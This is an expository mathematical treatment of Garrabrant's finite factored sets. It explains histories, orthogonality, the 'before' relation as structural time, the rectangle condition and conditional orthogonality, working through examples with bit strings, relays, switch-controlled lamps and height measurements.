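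There is no matching rule for intersections. Under {X, Y}, the histories of X and V have the factor X in common, but no variable with more than one value is a function of both X and V. Such a variable would be coarser than both, so it would put 00 with 01, 01 with 10, and 10 with 11, which leaves a single part. Two variables can also depend on the same factor even when the value of one doesn't rule out any value of the other, as with X and V.

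### Orthogonal and entangled partitions

Two partitions U and T are orthogonal, written U ⊥ T, if h(U) and h(T) have no factor in common. Otherwise they are entangled. In the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, X and Y are orthogonal, and V is entangled with both. Changing the basis to {X, V} makes X and V orthogonal and Y entangled with both.

The indiscrete partition has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to every partition. If we exclude it, X and Y are the only orthogonal pair in the two-bit set under {X, Y}, and the three-bit set has 39 orthogonal pairs out of more than 8.5 million. Three of these consist of two different factors, and the other 36 consist of one factor and one of the 12 partitions whose history is the other two factors.

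Garrabrant also characterizes orthogonality without using histories. U and T are orthogonal if and only if there is a set C of factors such that U is coarser than ⋁C and T is coarser than ⋁(B∖C). This means that U is a function of the factors in C and T is a function of the remaining factors. If such a C exists, then C contains h(U) and B∖C contains h(T), so the histories are disjoint. Conversely, if the histories are disjoint, we can take C = h(U). Then B∖C contains h(T), so T is coarser than ⋁(B∖C). A factor in neither history can go in either C or B∖C.

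Four basic properties follow:

- If U ⊥ T, then T ⊥ U.
- If U ⊥ R and T is coarser than U, then T ⊥ R.
- If U ⊥ R and T ⊥ R, then (U ∨ T) ⊥ R.
- U ⊥ U only if U is the indiscrete partition.

The first property holds because the definition is symmetric. The second holds because any set that generates U generates T, so h(U) contains h(T). The third follows from the union rule, because if neither h(U) nor h(T) overlaps h(R), their union does not overlap it either. The fourth holds because the overlap of h(U) with itself is h(U), and only the indiscrete partition has an empty history.

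Independence in probability lacks the third property. If each of the four strings has probability 1/4, then V is independent of X and of Y, but it is a function of X ∨ Y, so it is not independent of X ∨ Y. Orthogonality avoids this problem because V is not orthogonal to X or to Y under {X, Y}. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, independence is about whether one variable provides information about another, and orthogonality is about whether the same source of randomness influences both.

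Orthogonal variables are easily shown to be independent under every product distribution, meaning every distribution that makes the factors independent. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024), which extends the theory to infinite families of variables, uses a standard fact from probability. If the factors are independent, then functions of disjoint sets of factors are also independent, and orthogonal variables are functions of disjoint sets of factors. Mayer notes that it is not obvious in advance whether any other independences hold under all product distributions.

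A single distribution can have other independences, as the fair coins show, but they disappear when we adjust the probabilities. Suppose the second bit is 0 with probability 0.51. The bits are then equal with probability 0.51 if the first bit is 0 and 0.49 if it is 1, so X and V are dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example but mistakenly bias the first coin. As long as the second coin is fair, the bits are equal with probability 1/2 whatever the first bit is, so X and V stay independent.

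Orthogonality is also stronger than compatibility, the condition that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other. Suppose U ⊥ T, and let s be any element of a part u of U and r any element of a part t of T. With C = h(U), the element χ_C(s, r) agrees with s on all of h(U), so it lies in u. It agrees with r on all the other factors, which include h(T), so it also lies in t. Every part of U therefore meets every part of T.

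Compatible partitions need not be orthogonal. Every row of a chessboard contains squares of both colors, so row and color are compatible, but they are entangled when the factors are row and column. If a piece moves to the next row and stays in its column, the color of its square changes. Garrabrant told Filan that he worked with something like compatibility while developing the theory, and that orthogonality adds the condition that changing one variable doesn't change the other. This condition can't be stated without a factorization, because the factorization defines what it means to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

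### Before

U is before T if h(U) is a subset of h(T), and strictly before T if h(T) also contains a factor not in h(U).

Suppose that in the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, the first bit is 1 if the day is hot and the second is 1 if an ice-cream van comes by. If the van sells ice cream exactly on the hot days when it comes by, then W represents whether it sells any. The heat has history {X} and the sales have history {X, Y}, so the heat is strictly before the sales. Garrabrant told Filan that this is how to model a cause and its effect. One factor represents whatever goes into the cause and another represents the extra randomness that goes into the effect, so the effect has no factor of its own.

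Every partition is before itself, and if U is before T and T is before R, then U is before R. If U and T are both before R, so is U ∨ T, by the union rule. If U is coarser than T, then U is before T, but the converse does not hold. For example, under {X, Y}, X is before V although X is not a function of V.

As with orthogonality, there is a version without histories. U is before T exactly when every set of factors that fixes T also fixes U. We can also express the relation entirely in terms of orthogonality:

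U is before T if and only if every partition orthogonal to T is also orthogonal to U.

If U is before T, then h(T) contains h(U), so any history that does not overlap h(T) does not overlap h(U) either. Every partition orthogonal to T is therefore orthogonal to U. Conversely, suppose U is not before T. Then some factor b is in h(U) but not in h(T). Since h(b) = {b}, b is orthogonal to T but not to U. This also shows that we only need to check the factors, because if every factor orthogonal to T is orthogonal to U, then U is before T.

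This matters because, as Garrabrant said in the interview, we can more or less observe orthogonality through its connection to independence, which is not as true of time. The two-bit set shows how we can infer time from orthogonality. Each of X, Y and V is a function of the other two, so by the union rule the history of each lies inside the union of the other two histories. If we learn that X and V are orthogonal, we can order the partitions without knowing the factors. Every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V), and none is in h(V), so h(Y) contains h(X). By the same argument, h(Y) contains h(V). Since h(X) and h(V) are nonempty and disjoint, each is a strict subset of h(Y), so X and V are both strictly before Y. The same argument works for any three nontrivial partitions in which each is a function of the other two, regardless of the number of elements or factors.

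### Why Garrabrant calls this time

Garrabrant justifies the name mainly by the characterization in terms of orthogonality. He finds it natural to think of time as a closure property of orthogonality, meaning that anything orthogonal to the later variable is also orthogonal to the earlier one, and he thinks this idea makes sense outside his framework. He also notes that h(U) is exactly the set of factors that are before U, which he offers as a partial justification of the word "history". He acknowledges that this is circular, because the definition of "before" already uses histories.

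Garrabrant and colleagues, who call the relation structural time, add a more concrete reason. If U is before T and some process reveals the values of the factors one after another, they argue, the process always determines U no later than T. This claim needs the same strict reading as the history, in which a variable counts as determined only when the revealed factors would fix it whatever their values were. Without that reading, the claim can fail. In the three-bit set, let U be whether the first two bits are equal and let T be whether all three bits are 1. U is strictly before T, since h(U) = {B₁, B₂} and h(T) = {B₁, B₂, B₃}. But if the process starts by revealing that the first bit is 0, the answer for T is already "no", while U is still open.

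Only the indiscrete partition is strictly before a factor b in this order, because the history of b is {b}, whose only proper subset is the empty set. When Garrabrant described the factors as "initial" in the interview, Filan suggested that "primitive" was a better word, and Garrabrant then compared factors to primes. In the order of divisibility, the initial number is 1, and only 1 comes strictly before a prime.

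The relation gives no durations, and two variables may have no order. Under {X, Y}, neither X nor Y is before the other, but this does not mean that they happen at the same time. Different variables can also have the same history, and then each is before the other. The twelve partitions with the history {X, Y}, including V, W and D, are all before one another, even though D contains more information than the others.

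Garrabrant points out that factored sets have no arrows and nothing like parenthood, so they do not distinguish direct causes from indirect ones as a causal graph does. If A is strictly before B and B is strictly before C, then A is strictly before C, and the histories do not show whether A influences C only through B. He therefore reads "before" as ancestry. He sees this as an advantage for describing continuous time, where there is always another moment between any two.

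Van Merwijk's comments under the 2021 post show how the relation can differ from time in physics. He considers a field that evolves by a law that works the same way forwards and backwards in time, and takes its state at time 0 as the factors. The field's value at a place one second later depends on the initial values nearby, and its value there two seconds later depends on initial values in a wider region around it, so the first value is before the second. But the value one second before time 0 is also before the value two seconds before it, so values get later in both directions away from time 0. The value at one second is also before the value at minus two seconds, because it depends on a smaller region. Van Merwijk thought that the order running both ways from time 0 captured the symmetry of the laws, but he wasn't sure what to make of the last result.

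He also considers a computer that calculates a deterministic function, looking only at cases where it does so correctly. The output is then a function of the input, so it is coarser than the input and therefore before it, even though the computer reads the input first. If the computer can fail, the output also depends on whatever makes it fail, and van Merwijk is fairly sure that the result no longer holds. He is inclined to see the result as a desirable feature of the theory.

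Garrabrant relies on the same feature when he discusses decisions with Filan. A chess player chooses a move by thinking about its consequences, and the consequences follow from the move, so drawing the arrows can produce a loop. Garrabrant proposes treating the player's picture of the consequences as a coarser version of the consequences. A coarser description is never later than a finer description of the same thing, so the picture can come before the move and the move before what actually happens. This removes the loop only to the extent that the picture is accurate. If the player misjudges the position, the picture is not a function of the consequences, and the rule about coarser descriptions no longer applies.

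## History after conditioning on an event

A variable's history must be able to shrink or grow when we condition on an event, because learning something about the element of S can change which factors the variable depends on. We normally need both bits of a two-bit string to determine whether they are equal, but if we know that the first bit is 0, the second bit is enough. If we know instead that the bits are equal, each bit determines the other, although they were orthogonal before.

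An event E is a subset of S. To restrict a partition U to E, we remove the elements outside E from each part and discard any part that becomes empty. This leaves a partition of E, written U|E. If E is {00, 11}, then X|E and Y|E are both {{00}, {11}}, and V|E has a single part. Garrabrant calls a partition of a subset of S a subpartition of S and calls the subset its domain.

A subpartition is like a variable that has no value outside its domain, which differs from a variable with an extra value for "outside E". If E is x₀, then X|E has only one part, so we know its value without looking at any factor. Adding the rest of S as another part gives back X, whose history is {X}.

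### Two failures of the simplest definition

A set C of factors fixes U inside E if any two elements of E that agree on every factor in C lie in the same part of U. When E is all of S, the history of U is the smallest set of factors that fixes U. The simplest extension to other subsets E, taking the smallest set that fixes U inside E, fails in two ways on the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}.

Let E be {00, 11}, the event that the bits are equal. {X} fixes X inside E, and so does {Y}, because 00 and 11 have different second bits. The empty set does not, because 00 and 11 have different first bits. So {X} and {Y} are both minimal, and there is no smallest set that fixes X inside E. According to a note on the slides of *Finite Factored Sets*, the history "would not even be well defined" without a further condition.

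The earlier proof that the intersection of two generating sets also generates does not work here, because it applies one chimera function to the result of another. With s = 00 and t = 11, χ_{Y}(s, t) takes its second bit from 00 and its first bit from 11, which gives 10. This string is outside E, so the fact that {X} fixes X inside E does not apply to it.

Now let E be {01, 10, 11}, the event that at least one bit is 1. Inside E, {X} fixes X. The empty set does not, and neither does {Y}, because 01 and 11 have the same second bit but different first bits. So this time there is a smallest set, {X}. Similarly, the smallest set for Y is {Y}. The two sets are disjoint, so X and Y would count as orthogonal given E.

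But X and Y are not independent given E, because the second bit must be 1 whenever the first is 0. If all four strings are equally likely, each of the three strings in E has probability 1/3 given E. Each bit is then 1 with probability 2/3, so independence would make both bits 1 with probability 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because 11 is the only such string.

Under any product distribution that gives all four strings positive probability, including those with biased coins, P(x₀ ∩ E) · P(y₀ ∩ E) = P(01) · P(10), which is above zero. But P(x₀ ∩ y₀ ∩ E) · P(E) is zero, because 00 is not in E. The simplest definition would therefore make X and Y orthogonal given E even though they are dependent given E under all of these distributions.

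### The rectangle condition

Garrabrant's definition is the earlier one with E in place of S. A set C of factors generates U|E if χ_C(u, E) = u for every part u of U|E. The values on the factors outside C now come only from elements of E, and the resulting element must lie in u, hence in E.

This is equivalent to two conditions together:

- C fixes U inside E.
- χ_C(E, E) = E.

Mayer calls χ_C(E, E) = E the rectangle condition. When it holds, Garrabrant and colleagues say that C disintegrates E.

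The proof is the earlier one for partitions of S, with one extra step in each direction. If C generates U|E, then χ_C(s, t) is in E for all s and t in E. Since χ_C(s, s) = s, every element of E is also in χ_C(E, E), so the rectangle condition holds. Conversely, the rectangle condition puts χ_C(s, t) in E for all s and t in E, which lets us use the fact that C fixes U inside E.

Suppose we list the combinations of values that the factors in C take on E, and separately list those that the remaining factors take on E. The rectangle condition holds when every pairing of an entry from the first list with an entry from the second is in E. In Garrabrant's words, no factors in C "become entangled with any factors outside of C" when we condition on E. If we draw the two-bit set as a grid, with the first bit as the row and the second as the column, the condition holds for {X} when E consists of all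 the cells where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns.

E always lies inside χ_C(E, E), whose size is the product of the lengths of the two lists, so the rectangle condition holds exactly when this product equals the number of elements in E. For {X}, the condition fails when E is {00, 11} or {01, 10, 11}. In both cases each bit takes both values, so the product is 2 · 2 = 4, but the first set has two elements and the second has three. When E is all of S, the condition always holds, so the new definition agrees with the old one.

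If the rectangle condition holds for C, the factors in C are independent of the remaining factors given E, under any product distribution that gives E positive probability. This is because the probability of each element of E is the product of the probabilities of its entries in the two lists, and P(E) is the product of the two lists' total probabilities. If the condition fails, some entry from one list and some entry from the other combine to give an element outside E. When every element of S has positive probability, each of these entries can occur given E, but they cannot occur together, so the factors in C and the remaining factors are dependent given E. Mayer describes the condition as reflecting the requirement that these two sets of factors be independent.

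The table shows whether each of the two events meets each condition. Where the rectangle condition fails, the table also lists two elements of E and the element outside E that the chimera function makes from them.

| C | Fixes X inside {00, 11}? | Rectangle condition for {00, 11} | Fixes X inside {01, 10, 11}? | Rectangle condition for {01, 10, 11} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | no | holds | no | holds |
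| {X} | yes | fails: 00 and 11 give 01 | yes | fails: 01 and 10 give 00 |
| {Y} | yes | fails: 00 and 11 give 10 | no | fails: 10 and 01 give 00 |
| {X, Y} | yes | holds | yes | holds |

For each event, {X, Y} is the only set that meets both conditions, so it is the only set that generates X|E. Exchanging the two bits doesn't change either event, so {X, Y} is also the only set that generates Y|E. X and Y therefore both have history {X, Y} given either event, so they are no longer orthogonal after conditioning.

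### Why a smallest generating set now exists

Suppose C and C′ both generate U|E, and let s and t be elements of E. The proof uses the same chimera identity as before:

χ_{C∩C′}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_{C′}(s, t), t)

Because C′ generates U|E, χ_{C′}(s, t) lies in the same part of U|E as s. It is therefore in E, whereas 10 above was not. Both arguments of χ_C are in E and C generates U|E, so the right-hand side lies in the same part as χ_{C′}(s, t), and therefore as s. Hence C ∩ C′ generates U|E.

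As before, B is a generating set and there are finitely many of them, so their intersection is the smallest generating set. We call it the history of U given E, written h(U|E).

Garrabrant's Proposition 21 lists the basic properties of generation inside an event. The printed proof bases the first four parts on the equivalence between "C generates U" and "U is coarser than ⋁C". That equivalence is correct for partitions of S, but for an event it leaves out the rectangle condition. The four parts are still true, and the missing steps are short. Let U and T be partitions of E.

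1. If U is coarser than T and C generates T, then C generates U. C fixes T, and T determines U, so C fixes U. The rectangle condition involves only C and E, so if it holds for T it also holds for U.
2. If C generates both U and T, then C generates their common refinement. Two elements of E that agree on C share a part of U and a part of T, so they share a part of the common refinement. The rectangle condition is again the same condition.
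3. B generates U. All elements that agree on every factor are equal, so B fixes U. The rectangle condition holds because χ_B(s, t) = s.
4. The empty set generates U exactly when U has at most one part. Any two elements of E agree on every factor in the empty set, so it fixes U only if they all share a part. The rectangle condition holds because χ_{}(s, t) = t.

On all of S, adding factors to a generating set always gives another generating set. Inside an event E, this can fail because the larger set may not satisfy the rectangle condition. For example, V has only one part on E = {00, 11}, so the empty set generates V|E and is the history of V given E. The set {X} does not generate V|E, because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is not in E. The set {X, Y} does generate V|E.

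### How an event groups the factors

The rectangle condition depends on the event and not on U, so we can find all the sets of factors that satisfy it before we choose a variable. Suppose C and C′ satisfy it, and let s and t be elements of E. Three chimera identities show that it also holds for other sets:

- Complement: χ_{B∖C}(s, t) = χ_C(t, s), which is in E.
- Intersection: χ_{C∩C′}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_{C′}(s, t), t). The inner element is in E, so the outer one is too.
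- Union: χ_{C∪C′}(s, t) = χ_C(s, χ_{C′}(s, t)), which is in E for the same reason.

(In Garrabrant's printed proof, the line for intersections has the form of the identity for unions. Using the identity for intersections corrects it.)

For each factor b, let C_b be the intersection of all sets that contain b and satisfy the rectangle condition. B is one such set. By closure under intersection, C_b also satisfies the condition, so it is the smallest such set. We call the sets C_b the blocks of E.

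Two different blocks never overlap. Each block C_b is the smallest set that contains b and satisfies the rectangle condition. Suppose C_b and C_d share a factor a. If b were not in C_d, then the part of C_b outside C_d would contain b and satisfy the rectangle condition, by closure under complement and intersection. But it would lack a, so it would be smaller than C_b, a contradiction. So b is in C_d, and since C_b is the smallest such set containing b, C_b lies inside C_d. The same argument with b and d exchanged shows that C_d lies inside C_b, so the two blocks are equal.

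Every factor b is in its block C_b, so the blocks partition B. The sets that satisfy the rectangle condition are exactly the unions of blocks. If C satisfies the condition, it contains C_b for every b in C, so it is a union of blocks. Conversely, each block satisfies the condition, so any union of blocks does too. In the proof of the main theorem, the blocks correspond to the irreducible factors of a polynomial that describes E.

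To find h(U|E), we first find the blocks of E. We then keep each block A for which E contains two elements that agree on every factor outside A but lie in different parts of U. The history is the union of the blocks we keep.

The history h(U|E) satisfies the rectangle condition, so it is a union of blocks. We need to show that we keep exactly the blocks in the history. If a block A is not in the history, any two elements of E that agree outside A agree on the whole history, so they lie in the same part of U and we don't keep A. Conversely, suppose we don't keep A. Any two elements of E that agree on B∖A then lie in the same part of U, so B∖A determines U within E. B∖A also satisfies the rectangle condition, because A does. It therefore generates U|E and contains the history, so A is not in the history.

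The two-bit set has 15 nonempty events. The two factors form separate blocks for nine of them: the four single strings, the four parts of X and Y, and S itself. The factors form one block for the other six, which are v₀, v₁ and the four events with three strings. The table gives the histories for some of these events.

| Event E | Blocks | History of X given E | History of Y given E | History of V given E |
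|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | {X} and {Y} | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} |
| x₀ = {00, 01} | {X} and {Y} | {} | {Y} | {Y} |
| y₀ = {00, 10} | {X} and {Y} | {X} | {} | {X} |
| v₀ = {00, 11} | {X, Y} | {X, Y} | {X, Y} | {} |
| {01, 10, 11} | {X, Y} | {X, Y} | {X, Y} | {X, Y} |
| {11} | {X} and {Y} | {} | {} | {} |

A history shrinks when the event already determines some of the information. Given x₀, the first bit is fixed, so V depends only on the second bit. A history grows when the event joins factors into a larger block, as v₀ does for X and Y.

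With three bits, an event can join some factors and leave others separate. Let E be the event that the first two bits are equal, so E = {000, 001, 110, 111}. Within E, the third bit takes two values and the first two bits take two combinations, 00 and 11. The product is 4, the size of E, so {B₃} is separate from the other factors. The first bit also takes two values, but the other two bits take all four combinations. That product is 8, so {B₁} is not separate, and the same is true of {B₂}. The blocks are therefore {B₁, B₂} and {B₃}. Given E, the history of the first bit is {B₁, B₂}, the history of the third bit is {B₃}, and the history of whether all three bits are equal is all three factors.

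The procedure also gives the union rule for histories inside an event:

h((U ∨ T)|E) = h(U|E) ∪ h(T|E)

Two elements lie in different parts of U ∨ T exactly when they lie in different parts of U or of T. We therefore keep a block for U ∨ T exactly when we keep it for U or for T.

### Changing one factor at a time is not enough

On all of S, a factor b is in the history of U exactly when some two elements that differ only in b lie in different parts of U. Within an event E, only one direction of this test is guaranteed to hold. If two elements of E differ only in b and lie in different parts of U, they can't agree on every factor in the history of U given E, so b must be in that history.

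The test can miss factors, though. The event {00, 11} contains no two strings that differ in only one bit, so the test gives an empty history for X, although X takes two values there. In {01, 10, 11}, X separates 01 from 11, which differ only in the first bit, but not 10 from 11, which differ only in the second. The test therefore gives {X}, the answer we already rejected.

The earlier proof of the test relied on any set of factors that fixes U also generating it. Inside an event, B∖{b} can fix U without generating it, because it may not satisfy the rectangle condition. Then b shares a block with other factors, and we have to let all the factors in that block change at once. If every block has only one factor, the test works as before.

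### The "artificial history"

A 2021 forum post works through an example because its author found the definition of conditional orthogonality "very confusing" and had understood it only an hour earlier. The example uses points (a, b, c, d) with coordinates between −2 and 2, rounded to two decimal places if we want a finite set. Each coordinate is a factor, and E is the event that a + b + c = 1. The post suggests picturing E as a flat metal sheet leaning across the corner of a room, where a, b and c give the position of a point on the sheet and d is the time.

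To show that the first coordinate alone does not satisfy the rectangle condition, the post combines the first coordinate of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 1) with the other three coordinates of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7). Both points are in E, but the combined point, (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7), is not, because its first three coordinates add up to 1.3. Given E, the history of each of the first three coordinates consists of all three, and the history of d is d alone. On the metal sheet, the distance left is no longer orthogonal to the distance up, but both are still orthogonal to time.

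One commenter found it intuitive that a history should lose the factors whose values we can infer from E, but found the rectangle condition harder to understand. The commenter knew that conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, so histories must sometimes grow, and suggested that the condition artificially adds factors to represent the lost independence. But the condition mentions only E, and the commenter asked for a clearer way to see how it adds the right "artificial history" for a particular variable.

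If C is any minimal set of factors that fixes U inside E, then h(U|E) is the union of the blocks that contain a factor in C. The artificial history consists of the factors in those blocks that are not in C. E determines how the factors are grouped into blocks, and U determines which blocks are in h(U|E).

To prove this, let H = h(U|E). The enlarged set fixes U inside E because it contains C, and it satisfies the rectangle condition because it is a union of blocks. It therefore generates U|E and contains H. To show that H contains the enlarged set, let s and t be elements of E that agree on every factor in C ∩ H. The element χ_H(s, t) lies in E and in the same part of U as s. It agrees with t on every factor outside H and on those in C ∩ H, so it agrees with t on all of C. Since C fixes U inside E, χ_H(s, t) lies in the same part of U as t. So s and t are in the same part of U, and C ∩ H fixes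 U inside E. No proper subset of C does this, so C lies inside H. Since H is a union of blocks, it also contains the factors we added.

On {00, 11}, either {X} or {Y} fixes X, and adding the rest of the block to either set gives {X, Y}. The simplest definition failed on this event because it gave no way to choose between the two sets, but with blocks the choice doesn't matter.

Another reader of the post found it odd that the first two coordinates are not orthogonal given E even when they can be any real numbers. Every value of a can then occur with every value of b, because c can make up the difference. The reply was that orthogonality requires more than compatibility. Before we condition, we can change a and leave the other coordinates alone. Within E we can still change d alone, or change a, b and c together as long as they add up to 1, but we can't change a alone. We could lower b by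 the same amount whenever we raise a, but that operation doesn't come from the coordinates.

A similar example with three bits shows why this matters for probability. Let E be the event that the number of 1s is even, so E = {000, 011, 101, 110}. Each combination of the first two bits occurs exactly once in E, so the two bits are compatible given E. Within E, any single factor takes 2 values and the other two factors together take 4 combinations of values. The rectangle condition would require all 8 pairings to be in E, but E has only 4 elements, so no single factor satisfies it. No pair does either, because the condition holds for a set of factors exactly when it holds for the complement. All three factors therefore form one block, and the history of each bit given E is {B₁, B₂, B₃}.

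Suppose the bits are independent, none of them is certain, and the third is 1 with probability p. The first two bits are independent given E exactly when P(000) · P(110) = P(011) · P(101). Cancelling the probabilities of the first two bits gives (1 − p)² = p², so the first two bits are dependent given E unless p = 1/2.

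## Conditional orthogonality

In this section, X, Y and Z can be any partitions of S, not only the ones from the two-bit set. X and Y are orthogonal given an event E, written X ⊥ Y | E, if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) have no factor in common. They are orthogonal given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if they are orthogonal given every part z of Z.

The definition checks each part of Z separately because conditional independence must also hold within each part. Garrabrant and colleagues call the relation structural independence and also check it for each value of Z.

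If Z is the indiscrete partition, its only part is S, so X ⊥ Y | Z is the same as X ⊥ Y. If Z is the discrete partition, each part contains one element. Every variable has a single value on each part, so every history given a part is empty and X ⊥ Y | Z holds for all X and Y.

Between these extremes, refining Z can make two variables entangled or orthogonal. In the three-bit set, the first two bits are orthogonal. Conditioning on whether they are equal makes them entangled, just as two bits are entangled given that at least one of them is 1. Conditioning on D makes them orthogonal again.

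### Splitting the factors into two groups

As with ordinary orthogonality, there is a version of the definition that doesn't mention histories. X ⊥ Y | E if and only if there is a set C of factors such that:

- χ_C(E, E) = E
- C fixes X inside E
- B∖C fixes Y inside E

Suppose there is such a C. The first two conditions mean that C generates X|E, so C contains h(X|E). The rectangle condition also holds for the complement, B∖C, so B∖C generates Y|E and contains h(Y|E). The two histories are therefore disjoint.

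Conversely, suppose the histories are disjoint, and let C be h(X|E). C satisfies the first two conditions because it generates X|E. B∖C contains h(Y|E), which fixes Y inside E, so B∖C also fixes Y inside E.

To show that X and Y are orthogonal given E, we therefore only need to find one way to split the factors into two groups such that E respects the split, X depends only on the first group, and Y depends only on the second. To show that they are orthogonal given a partition Z, we need such a split for every part of Z, and different parts can have different splits.

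### Four pairs of variables on three bits

For two bits s and t, let s ⊕ t be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Then s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ is 1 when the string s₁s₂s₃ has an odd number of 1s.

We also need two variables, the lamps L and L′, that depend on the position s₁ of a switch. If s₁ = 0, L shows s₂ and L′ shows s₃. If s₁ = 1, L shows s₃ and L′ shows s₂.

The table lists the histories for all four pairs. The last two columns give the histories when the variable in the "Given" column is 0 and when it is 1.

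| Pair | Variable | Given | No condition | Value 0 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | (s₁, s₂) | s₁ | {B₁, B₂} | {B₂} | {B₂} |
| | (s₁, s₃) | s₁ | {B₁, B₃} | {B₃} | {B₃} |
| Chain | s₁ | s₁ ⊕ s₂ | {B₁} | {B₁, B₂} | {B₁, B₂} |
| | s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ | s₁ ⊕ s₂ | {B₁, B₂, B₃} | {B₃} | {B₃} |
| One-sided | s₂ | s₁ | {B₂} | {B₂} | {B₂} |
| | L | s₁ | {B₁, B₂, B₃} | {B₂} | {B₃} |
| Swap | L | s₁ | {B₁, B₂, B₃} | {B₂} | {B₃} |
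| | L′ | s₁ | {B₁, B₂, B₃} | {B₃} | {B₂} |

All four pairs are entangled without conditioning. All but the one-sided pair are orthogonal given the partition in the "Given" column.

**Common cause.** The variables (s₁, s₂) and (s₁, s₃) both include the first bit, so their histories share B₁. The event s₁ = 0 contains the four strings 000, 001, 010 and 011. B₁ has only one value there, and the other two factors take all four combinations, so each factor is a block of its own. Within the event, the first variable separates {000, 001} from {010, 011}, which requires only B₂, and the second separates {000, 010} from {001, 011}, which requires only B₃. The same happens when s₁ = 1.

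The chain works like a message that passes through two unreliable relays. The sender sends the bit s₁. The first relay flips it if s₂ = 1, so the relay passes on s₁ ⊕ s₂. The second relay flips what it receives if s₃ = 1, so s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ arrives.

Suppose each relay flips the bit with probability 1/10. If the sender sends a 0, a 0 arrives when neither relay flips it or both do, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the sender sends a 1, a 0 arrives with probability 0.18. But once we know the first relay passed on a 0, a 0 arrives with probability 0.9 whatever the sender sent.

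Given s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 0, which is the earlier event that the first two bits are equal, the history of s₁ grows from {B₁} to {B₁, B₂}. The bit that arrives then equals s₃, so its history shrinks to {B₃}. If s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 1, the bit that arrives is the opposite of s₃, and its history is again {B₃}. B₂ is not in this history because the bit that arrives depends on B₂ only through s₁ ⊕ s₂, which is fixed in both cases.

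This growth is easy to overlook. The bit the sender sends, the bit the first relay passes on and the bit the receiver gets form a three-bit string. In terms of that string, the factors are the first bit, whether the first two bits are equal, and whether the last two are equal. A reader of Garrabrant's posts proposed this factorization as a model for one of his examples, but said that the history of the first bit given the second was the first factor alone. The correct history contains the first two factors, as the reader then agreed. The mistake didn't affect the conclusion, because neither of those factors is in the history of the third bit given the second.

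Given s₁ = 1, lamp L shows s₃, so its history is {B₃}, while the history of s₂ is {B₂}. These histories are disjoint, so s₂ and L are orthogonal given this event. Given s₁ = 0, L shows s₂, and both histories are {B₂}. Since the definition requires disjoint histories in both parts, s₂ and L are not orthogonal given the partition by s₁. If the bits are fair coins, s₂ and L are independent when s₁ = 1 and equal when s₁ = 0, so overall they agree three quarters of the time.

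**Swap.** L and L′ are orthogonal given s₁, although their histories differ between its parts. When the switch is at 0, L has history {B₂} and L′ has history {B₃}. When it is at 1, the histories are swapped.

Garrabrant pointed out that the history of X is defined given each part z of a partition Z, but not given Z itself. He added that one could define the history of X given Z as the union of those histories, but the definition of conditional orthogonality would not use it.

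The swap example shows why conditional orthogonality does not require these unions to be disjoint. Over the two positions of the switch, the union of the conditional histories is {B₂, B₃} for both L and L′, so requiring disjoint unions would make L and L′ entangled given s₁. But in each position the lamps show two different bits, so they are independent given s₁ under every product distribution. The requirement would therefore make the theorem that equates conditional orthogonality with conditional independence false.

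L and L′ do depend on each other if we don't know the switch's position. Suppose the switch is equally likely to be in either position, s₂ is 1 with probability 0.8 and s₃ is 1 with probability 0.2. Each lamp then shows 1 with probability 0.5, so if the lamps were independent, both would show 1 with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, because both lamps show 1 only if both bits are 1.

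The swap also raises the question of whether we can compare histories across parts. L given s₁ = 0 and L′ given s₁ = 1 have the same history, {B₂}. Garrabrant defines orthogonality for any two subpartitions, even when their domains differ, so these two are entangled. But no string belongs to both domains, and he writes that it is unclear whether orthogonality is philosophically meaningful in such cases. Conditional orthogonality avoids this problem because it only compares the histories of two variables within the same part.

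### A height and two measurements

The metal-sheet example contained no interesting case of conditional orthogonality, so a second example by the same author followed the next day. In it, Bob and Charlie each measure Alice's height, with instruments whose errors are independent. Their readings are dependent, because they will usually be close to each other. But once Alice's height is known, Bob's reading gives no further information about Charlie's.

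The elements of the set are triples (a, ε_b, ε_c), where a is Alice's height, ε_b is Bob's error and ε_c is Charlie's error. The factors are A, E_B and E_C, one for each coordinate. Bob's reading is a + ε_b and Charlie's is a + ε_c.

Bob's reading has history {A, E_B} and Charlie's has history {A, E_C}, so they are entangled through A. Conditioning on Alice being 2 metres tall fixes a and leaves the errors free, so the factors remain separate. Bob's reading is now 2 metres plus his error, with history {E_B}, and Charlie's has history {E_C}. The same argument works for any height, so the readings are orthogonal given A.

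The height and the two readings would be a poor choice of factors, though they might seem more natural. Suppose that Alice is 199, 200 or 201 cm tall and that each error is −1, 0 or 1 cm, which gives 27 triples. The readings then range from 198 to 202 cm. No triple combines a height of 199 cm with a reading of 202 cm, so the height and the readings don't form a factorization. If we allowed larger errors so that every combination could occur, we could use them as factors, but then every product distribution would make the readings independent of the height, and we couldn't learn anything about the height from them.

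We can still describe each element by Alice's height and the two readings, as a footnote to the example points out. The factors are then the height, Bob's reading minus the height, and Charlie's reading minus the height. This only renames the elements, so the results are the same.

If we condition on Bob's reading instead of Alice's height, the answer depends on what he reads. The table shows the 27-triple version.

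| Bob's reading | Possible pairs of height and Bob's error | History of Alice's height | History of Charlie's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | (199, −1) | {} | {E_C} |
| 199 | (199, 0), (200, −1) | {A, E_B} | {A, E_B, E_C} |
| 200 | (199, 1), (200, 0), (201, −1) | {A, E_B} | {A, E_B, E_C} |
| 201 | (200, 1), (201, 0) | {A, E_B} | {A, E_B, E_C} |
| 202 | (201, 1) | {} | {E_C} |

Given any of Bob's three middle readings, Alice's height and Bob's error determine each other, so A and E_B form one block and Alice's height is not orthogonal to Charlie's reading. If Bob reads 198 or 202, only one height is possible, so the height has an empty history and is orthogonal to Charlie's reading. Alice's height and Charlie's reading are therefore orthogonal given two of Bob's five readings, but not given the partition by Bob's reading.

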